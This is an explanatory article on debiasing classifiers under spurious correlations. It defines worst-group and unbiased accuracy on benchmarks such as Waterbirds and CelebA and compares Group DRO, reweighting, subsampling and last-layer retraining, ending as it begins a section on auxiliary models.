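# Debiasing classifiers without group labels: auxiliary models and committees compared with Group DRO

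## What is a spurious correlation, and how is its harm measured?

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and some other property of the input that holds in the training data but does not define the label, so it may not hold in new data. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, can come to rely on such a link. It then scores well on data that resemble its training set but fails where the link does not hold. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) cite two practical failures. Chest X-ray classifiers relied on physical features of the scanner and did not generalize to new hospitals, and hate-speech detectors relied on differences in dialect, which gave them a disproportionate false-positive rate.

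Researchers mostly study the problem on datasets where they know the link in advance. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the best known of these, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards and the like) from landbirds (all other species). The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right.

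In Waterbirds, the image background is the spurious attribute, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Their table appears to swap both the bird names and the background names, so the counts are matched to groups here as in Sagawa and colleagues.) Examples that the spurious attribute would classify correctly are bias-aligned, and those it would classify wrongly are bias-conflicting. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Since the training data already have class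 labels, adding group labels only requires labeling the spurious attribute.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Every example counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a standard image network this way. It classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water correctly, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. A network that read nothing except the background would get the last two groups entirely wrong, so this one had learned something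 about birds too. The background still misled it often enough to cost more than a quarter of the images in each of those groups.

### When a correlation does harm

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formal definition. Write $x_{\text{core}}$ for the features that really determine the label $y$. An attribute $a$ is spuriously correlated with $y$ if

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p_{\text{train}}(a \mid x_{\text{core}}),$$

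while the two probabilities are equal in the test data. In words, the label carries extra information about the attribute during training, and that information is gone at test time.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model trained on that data may or may not rely on it. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* with Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour. They varied the bias-aligned share of the 60,000 training images from 95% to 99.5% and gave each remaining image one of the other nine colours. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, of which 90 are bias-conflicting. When 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned, those 90 groups contain 300 images in total, about three each.

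Nam and colleagues used ERM to train a network to read digits when 99% of the training images had the colour associated with their digit. The network got 50.3% right on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute, accuracy was 99.97%. They attribute the difference to colour being easier to learn than digit shape. The strength of a correlation alone therefore does not determine how much harm it does, so the harm has to be measured from the model's errors in each group.

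(Colored MNIST exists in several versions, and their scores are not comparable. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses one with five classes, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) one in which 25% of the labels are noisy by construction.)

### Three accuracies

Let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$ that the classifier gets right, let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the data, and let there be $m$ groups. Then

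$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} p_g \,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{unbiased accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g} \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g.$$

Average accuracy weights each group by how common it is, unbiased accuracy weights all groups equally, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Yang and colleagues call unbiased accuracy "adjusted accuracy", and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it "average group accuracy".

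Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets evenly between land and water backgrounds, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. The share of correct test answers is therefore not the average accuracy in the sense above. To compute that average, they weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the *training* set, and later users of Waterbirds have to do the same to get comparable numbers.

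### The other standard datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to predict whether a person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The 162,770 training images divide into 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word (*no*, *never*, *nobody* or *nothing*). According to Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 76% of pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of pairs without one. The 206,175 training pairs fall into six groups. The three groups without negation have between 57,498 and 67,376 pairs each, and those with negation have 11,158 (contradiction), 1,992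 (neutral) and 1,521 (entailment).

CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. Researchers usually evaluate classifiers on 16 groups, one for each pairing of identity and label, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A coarser version records only whether a comment mentions any identity, which gives 148,186 non-toxic comments without a mention, 90,337 non-toxic with one, 17,784 toxic with one and 12,731 toxic without. Yang and colleagues use a smaller training set of 148,304 comments, whose smallest group has 1,003.

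The strength of the association between label and attribute varies widely across datasets. Yang and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found 0.87 for Waterbirds, 0.31 for CelebA, 0.25 for MultiNLI and 0.19 for CivilComments. They count only the first two as true cases of spurious correlation. In their scheme, MultiNLI's main problem is that one attribute value is rare, while CivilComments has both rare attributes and a rare class.

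### CelebA worked through

Liu and colleagues report their ERM classifier's accuracy on each CelebA group. Multiplying each accuracy by the group's size in the training set gives the number of images from that group the classifier would get right in a set with the same group sizes.

| Group | Training images | ERM accuracy | Images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 47.2% | 655 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 89.1% | 20,386 |
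| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 99.3% | 66,406 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 95.1% | 68,119 |
| All | 162,770 | | 155,566 |

Average accuracy is 155,566 / 162,770, or 95.6%, as Liu and colleagues also report. Unbiased accuracy is (47.2 + 89.1 + 99.3 + 95.1) / 4, or about 82.7%. Worst-group accuracy is 47.2%. The three scores for this one classifier span almost 50 points. Someone who watched only the average would hardly notice the failure on blond men or its repair, because they are so few that classifying all of them correctly would raise the average by less than half a point, to 96.0%.

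The same calculation works for the other datasets for which Liu and colleagues report group accuracies. The unbiased column in this table is the unweighted mean of those accuracies.

| ERM classifier of Liu and colleagues | Average | Unbiased | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 82.7% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 81.3% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 92.6% | 77.3% | 57.4% |

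MultiNLI looks different from the other datasets. Its average and unbiased accuracies are nearly equal, and its worst group (neutral pairs with negation) is not its smallest (entailment pairs with negation), on which the classifier scored 80.4%. On CivilComments, the classifier got only 57% to 75% of toxic comments right, whichever identity they mentioned, so much of the gap probably comes from the scarcity of toxic comments rather than from the identities.

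The accuracy of an ERM baseline also depends on how well it is tuned. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% from ERM with standard settings, and Liu and colleagues got 47.2%. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% after trying 50 random combinations of settings and keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. A new method's improvement over ERM can shrink or disappear when the baseline is better tuned.

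### Bias-conflicting accuracy is a fourth quantity

Some papers report accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, which can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the shortcut is "women are blond, men are not", so the bias-conflicting examples are blond men and non-blond women. In the worked example, accuracy is 47.2% on blond men and 95.1% on non-blond women. The mean of the two is about 71%, but pooling the images would give 94% because there are about 52 non-blond women for every blond man.

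*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) reports three accuracy measures for the same model, a classifier trained by ERM on image features learned without class labels. On CelebA hair colour, the model had an unbiased accuracy of 80.5%, a bias-conflicting accuracy of 66.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 38.5%. Treating the bias-conflicting accuracy as the worst-group accuracy would therefore understate the harm by 28 points.

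CelebA also shows that bias-conflicting groups are not always rare, since non-blond women are the largest of its four groups. The gender rule would classify just 55% of the training images correctly, compared with 85% for always answering "not blond". Gender still affects the probability that a person in the training set is blond, which is 24% for women and 2% for men. The usual description, in which a large bias-aligned majority far outnumbers a small bias-conflicting minority, fits Waterbirds and Colored MNIST well but CelebA only in part.

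Papers define "unbiased accuracy" differently. One definition is the mean accuracy over all groups. With two labels and two attribute values, half of the groups are bias-conflicting, so this equals the mean of the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracies. On the Colored MNIST of Nam and colleagues, 90 of the 100 groups are bias-conflicting, so unbiased accuracy mostly reflects those groups. At a 99% bias-aligned share, ERM scored 44.8% on bias-conflicting images and had an unbiased accuracy of 50.3%. Kim and colleagues instead average the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracies within each class, which would give roughly 72% for the same results.

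One CelebA table in Kim and colleagues' paper contains an error. It lists ERM with an unbiased accuracy of 95.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. Unbiased accuracy is the mean over the four groups, so with one group at 47.2% it cannot exceed 86.8%, even if the other three are perfect. The 95.6% is the average accuracy that Liu and colleagues report.

### Can one number capture the harm?

Bell and colleagues proposed a measure of the harm itself. They train one model by ERM and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels of the worst test group. Their measure, $K$, is the logarithm of the ratio of the reweighted model's probability to the ERM model's, so it is high when the reweighted model does much better on that group. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments,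 0.80 for their version of Colored MNIST and −0.15 for MultiNLI. It is much higher for CelebA than for Waterbirds, although CelebA's label and attribute are much more weakly associated. This fits the finding of Nam and colleagues that the harm depends on more than the strength of the association.

If $K$ captures what a benchmark measures, then benchmarks with similar $K$ should rank debiasing methods similarly. MultiNLI failed this test, so a gain on MultiNLI is rather weak evidence about spurious correlations in general. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA also correlate only mildly across methods.

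Worst-group accuracy is still usually the primary measure reported. Its main weakness is that the worst group is often too small for a reliable estimate. In the reproducibility study mentioned above, the validation splits held two examples per minority group, so accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models.

### Why group labels are hard to come by

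All of these measures except average accuracy require group labels on the test data. Methods that use the labels in training, of which Group DRO is the standard one, also require them on every training example. These labels are easy to get on some benchmarks. The researchers chose the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, CelebA comes with 40 annotated attributes per image, and on MultiNLI a search for four words is enough. In other settings, people have to label the data by hand. Liu and colleagues point out that for CivilComments, someone has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Nam and colleagues add that annotators need a clear understanding of the bias, and Kim and colleagues that even a small labelled set can be expensive, because real attributes often have many rare values or occur several at a time.

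Each added spurious attribute also multiplies the number of groups, because with $M$ attributes there is one group for every combination of the label and the attributes' values. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images to text, partly on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. Each of these three properties has two values, so there are eight groups. Model size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05, compared with 0.68 for accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet), so larger models have not solved the problem.

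The harder problem is that one may not know which attribute to label. For example, someone has to suspect that the scanner matters before recording which scanner took each X-ray. There are many candidates. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 distinct types of spurious correlation, starting from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. It used human and machine annotation, together with synthetic test images, to pick out the errors that came from spurious correlations. The best of the 15 models tested answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. The project found the attributes by examining errors, whereas group labelling requires knowing the attribute at the outset.

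## How does Group DRO use group labels?

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, uses group labels to change what training minimizes. Where ERM minimizes the average loss over all examples, Group DRO minimizes the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. With $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, the objective of Sagawa and colleagues is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

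Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for the worst case among a set of distributions that the test data might follow. A broad set can include distributions that would never occur, which makes the model too cautious. Sagawa and colleagues allow only mixtures of the known groups, in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group, which is why the formula takes the maximum of the group losses. The network never receives the group as an input, so the trained classifier works on examples without group labels.

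The worst group can change from one training step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to minimize directly. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
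3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the network with a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

An earlier algorithm selected the group with the highest average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. By changing the group weights gradually, they could prove that, for convex losses, the error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the training time.

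In practice, each step uses a batch of examples and updates the weights of all groups in the batch together. The table shows one such update for the Waterbirds groups, with invented losses and the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used.

| Group | Invented loss | Weight before | Before × exp(0.1 × loss) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.2525 | 0.231 |
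| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.2576 | 0.236 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.2763 | 0.253 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.3054 | 0.280 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | 1.0918 | 1.000 |

The network then takes a gradient step on $0.231 L_1 + 0.236 L_2 + 0.253 L_3 + 0.280 L_4$. Waterbirds on land carry 28% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. Most of that difference comes from starting with equal weights, since a single update changes little. But the updates compound, so if the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, the weights would be about 0.02, 0.03, 0.11 and 0.84. In real training, the loss of a heavily weighted group falls, and the weight shifts to whichever group then has the highest loss.

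### Why regularization is essential

Sagawa and colleagues found that this procedure can fail completely on a large network. Such a network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, including the worst one, and leaves almost no loss for Group DRO to reduce. With standard settings, both ERM and Group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On the CelebA test set, both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

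Group DRO started to work once the network could no longer fit all of its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds of regularization, which limits how closely a network fits that data. One was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to keep the parameters small. They raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI.

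| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularization made ERM worse on the two image datasets. When a network cannot fit every training example, ERM leads it to misclassify the rare ones, because they hardly affect the average loss. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM classified only 40.4% of its worst training group correctly, against 93.4% for Group DRO. Both figures fell by less than seven points on the test set.

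The Waterbirds results do not entirely fit this account. Group DRO beat ERM there by 17 points under standard training, even though both fit the training set perfectly. Many different networks can fit the same training set, and the two methods probably found different ones.

The regularized ERM networks are also weak baselines. It is fairer to compare Group DRO's 88.3% on CelebA with the 41.1% of standard ERM than with the 25.0% of an ERM network stopped after one epoch. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times separately for each method, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, while ERM reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%.

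### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularized network overfits small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

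The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter. At $C = 2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation set, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The term does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not change any group's gradient and only gives small groups more weight. Training therefore keeps reducing a small group's loss after it matches the other groups' losses.

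The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At $C = 4$ it overcompensated on Waterbirds, and the small groups gained at the expense of landbirds on land. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) likewise reports an improvement on Waterbirds and none on CelebA or MultiNLI. The difference between Waterbirds and CelebA is plausible, since even the smallest CelebA group has 1,387 images.

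### Reweighting and subsampling

Group reweighting and group subsampling are simpler ways to use the same labels. Reweighting samples the training data so that, on average, each batch contains the same number of examples from every group. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains by ERM on what is left. That leaves 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs on MultiNLI.

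Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with Group DRO, tuning each as thoroughly as their ERM baseline. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

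Among the three methods that use group labels, the only statistically significant lead was Group DRO's on MultiNLI. Subsampling was by far the fastest of the three, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO. When ERM was thoroughly tuned, Group DRO beat it by less than two points on Waterbirds.

On MultiNLI, only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn much more than the negation cue to do well. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing the groups is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because it discards most of the data needed to learn the rest of the task or, with early-stopped reweighting, ends training before the classifier sees them. Group DRO can instead shift its weights only as much as the losses require.

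Sagawa and colleagues had also found reweighting weak on MultiNLI, where it scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%. Equal weights do not produce equal losses when some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses some fixed weights lead to the Group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem. For non-convex losses there may be no such weights. In their counterexample with two data points, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

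### Why discarding data can beat reweighting it

Subsampling can throw away 95% of a training set, but it loses less accuracy under weak regularization than reweighting, which keeps all the data and gives rare examples more weight. When Idrissi and colleagues looked only at networks trained with little weight decay (a form of $\ell_2$ penalty) and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 12.0 points for reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO, and 1.5 for subsampling.

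They explain this with a result about linear classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, logistic regression without regularization converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Only the positions of those nearest examples determine the boundary, so multiplying an example's loss by 10 doesn't change it, although deleting one of the nearest examples can.

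*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why deleting examples should help. The more examples one draws from a distribution with tails, the farther out the most extreme one tends to lie. For a normal distribution, this distance grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations, or about 2.8 for 56 draws and 4.0 for 3,498. If two classes of those sizes lie on a line with equal spread, the larger class reaches about 1.2 standard deviations farther toward the other. The maximum-margin boundary, halfway between the two nearest examples, therefore moves about 0.6 standard deviations into the smaller class's side. Making the classes equal in size moves the boundary back to the middle.

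When the classes are the same size but contain groups of unequal size, the boundary tilts instead of shifting, and the classifier depends on the spurious attribute. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this tilt disappears as the groups grow if the data have no tails, as with a uniform distribution, so discarding data brings no such benefit in that case.

To check this on real data, they reduced the features of trained networks to the four directions with the most variation and fitted linear classifiers to them. Balancing the groups by subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The features did have tails, but these results do not show that real training reaches the maximum-margin boundary. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained final layers for ten times the usual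 number of steps and found that they were still some way from that boundary. The theory probably describes a tendency that helps subsampling, but it is unclear how much of the benefit this tendency accounts for.

Reweighting with early stopping is partly a form of subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting draws examples with replacement, so a short training run leaves many examples from the large groups unseen. On CelebA, one epoch of group-balanced sampling shows the network each blond man about 29 times but only about 44% of the non-blond faces.

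### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods train the whole network with group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether that is necessary. Such a network has a backbone, which turns an input into features, and a last layer, which combines the features linearly into a prediction. It could fail on rare groups because the backbone never learned the right features, or because the last layer gives too much weight to the wrong ones.

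Their experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the last layer causes the low worst-group accuracy. A network trained by ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network trained without any bias-conflicting images scored 94% on grey backgrounds, though only 38.4% on ordinary ones.

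These networks had already learned general features from ImageNet, a large image collection, but networks trained from scratch gave similar results on other data. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, which defined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier on its features could still classify the bottom picture with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing. The new classifier was unreliable when the bottom picture showed cars and trucks and the correlation was perfect, so the problem is sometimes in the backbone.

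Deep feature reweighting first trains a network by ERM without group labels. It then freezes the backbone and replaces the last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small group-balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues drew that set from the validation data, using every example from the smallest group and the same number from each other group. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty that pushes the last layer's weights on most features towards zero.

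| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining came within about three points of Group DRO or beat it, without any group labels on the training set. The Waterbirds result benefits from the evenly split validation set, because one drawn at random from the training data would contain far fewer examples from the rare groups.

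Hill and colleagues later varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining improved significantly on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

Balancing the groups is not enough, though, if the last layer is trained on examples the backbone has already seen. Nguyen and colleagues trained the last layer on such examples with Group DRO, which adjusts the balance automatically, and worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA. It was 89.6% and 90.6% when they held back 30% of the training set from the backbone and trained the last layer on that. They attribute the gap to the network memorizing the examples it has seen, which leaves almost no loss to learn from and makes the features of those examples unlike those of new examples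 from the same group.

### A reference point rather than an upper bound

Group DRO uses information that label-free methods lack, but its score is not a reliable upper limit on what they could achieve. Last-layer retraining beat it on Waterbirds with far fewer group labels. On CelebA, Nguyen and colleagues reached 90.6% with group labels on 30% of the training set, compared with the 88.3% they cite for Group DRO with all of them. Group DRO's reported scores also vary between papers. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' paper and 87.1% in that of Idrissi and colleagues. A label-free method could therefore score higher than Group DRO without having learned more than group labels could provide.

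Group DRO assigns each example to exactly one group, which is a weakness on CivilComments, where the 16 evaluation groups overlap. Idrissi and colleagues therefore trained it on the coarse four-group version, and Nguyen and colleagues used only the label and whether a comment mentions Black people. In both cases, training minimizes the largest loss over groups that differ from the 16 used in evaluation. Last-layer retraining has the same problem with overlapping groups, so Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

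Making a separate group for every combination would avoid the overlap, but eight identities and two labels give 512 groups, many of them tiny. Sagawa and colleagues tested a milder case on CelebA. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as smiling and eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, about eight points below the 86.7% it reached with the correct groups but far above ERM's 37.8%.

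Tiny groups are a problem even when the labels are exact, because Group DRO gives them a large weight and the network can memorize them. Nguyen and colleagues found that Group DRO's worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 epochs, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. Strong penalties are a risky remedy, since Group DRO failed altogether on CelebA with $\lambda = 1$. Applying Group DRO only to the last layer worked better. With 30% of the training set held back for this stage, it reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 79.8% and 78.3% when Group DRO retrained the whole network on the same examples.

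*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested greater imbalance on a two-class Colored MNIST, and no method in the comparison averaged above 77%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 70.7% when 95% of the images were bias-aligned and 38.7% when 99% were. It was 44.1% when one group was missing from training, because Group DRO weights group losses and a group without examples has no loss.

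Their own method adds a penalty to the worst-group loss. The penalty discourages the last layer from relying on the difference in average features between groups that share a label but differ in the spurious attribute, and encourages it to use the difference between groups that share the attribute but not the label. This raised the two scores to 56.0% and 59.6%. On Waterbirds the method scored 91.2% against 78.6% for Group DRO, but that baseline is unusually low. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO, which would erase the gain.

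Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the examples within each group look the same in training and test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) broke this assumption on CelebA by restricting the blond men group to men without glasses in training and men with glasses in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the standard split to 59.8%. Retraining the last layer on group-balanced training data had the same weakness, with worst-group accuracy falling from 80.7% to 50.3%.

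Their hierarchical extension also prepares for changes within each group. Let $z(x)$ be the features that the backbone computes for an input and $h$ the last layer. The extension minimizes

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \, \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(h(z'), y)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over group $g$. For each example, the algorithm takes one step from $z(x)$ in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls the result back if it has left the permitted radius. It then updates the group weights and the network as in Group DRO, using the loss at the shifted point. The radius shrinks with $\sqrt{n_g}$, like the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, so waterbirds on land get a radius about eight times that of landbirds on land. But where the size adjustment only gives a small group more weight, the extension also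 changes what the network learns from its examples.

On the shifted CelebA, the extension reached 72.1%, 12 points above Group DRO but 18 below its own 90.4% on the standard split. The gain over Group DRO was smaller on Waterbirds, where the extension scored 93.7% and Group DRO 91.7%. For this test, Jo and colleagues trained on data where the only waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl, then tested on seabirds. Group DRO had scored lower on the standard split, at 90.6%, which they attributed to three landbird species that Waterbirds labels as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the standard split, so the shift lowered its accuracy by about two points.

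## How can a model's mistakes stand in for missing group labels?

A model that relies on a spurious attribute gets most bias-aligned examples right and many bias-conflicting ones wrong, so its mistakes help indicate which group an example belongs to. Several methods that work without group labels train an auxiliary model, find the training examples it fails on, and give those examples more weight when training the final classifier. This works only if most of the auxiliary model's failures come from relying on the spurious attribute.

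### Why networks learn some spurious attributes first

These methods assume that a spurious attribute does harm when it is easier to learn than the features that define the label, so the network learns it first. In the Colored MNIST experiments of Nam and colleagues, the correlation between colour and digit lowered a digit classifier's accuracy on unbiased data by 46 points, but a colour classifier's by only 0.03 points.

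Corrupted CIFAR-10 showed the same asymmetry. In this dataset of small photographs, each type of object usually appears with its own type of image corruption, such as fog or pixelation. The correlation cut accuracy at naming the object from 80.0% to 22.7%, but accuracy at naming the corruption fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it does not.

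They also tracked the training loss over time. Under malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples dropped quickly to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and fell only once the bias-aligned loss was near zero. Under benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. Mistakes therefore indicate group membership best early in training, and only when the bias is malignant. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reached a similar conclusion using prediction depth, which measures how many layers a network needs to reach its final prediction. Spurious features were harmful only when they were easier to learn than the real ones, and prediction depth could reveal the harmful ones early in training.

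Until recently, there was little theory to explain these observations. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small artificial problem. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. A network can read the third value with a linear feature, but it must combine the first two values to follow the true rule.

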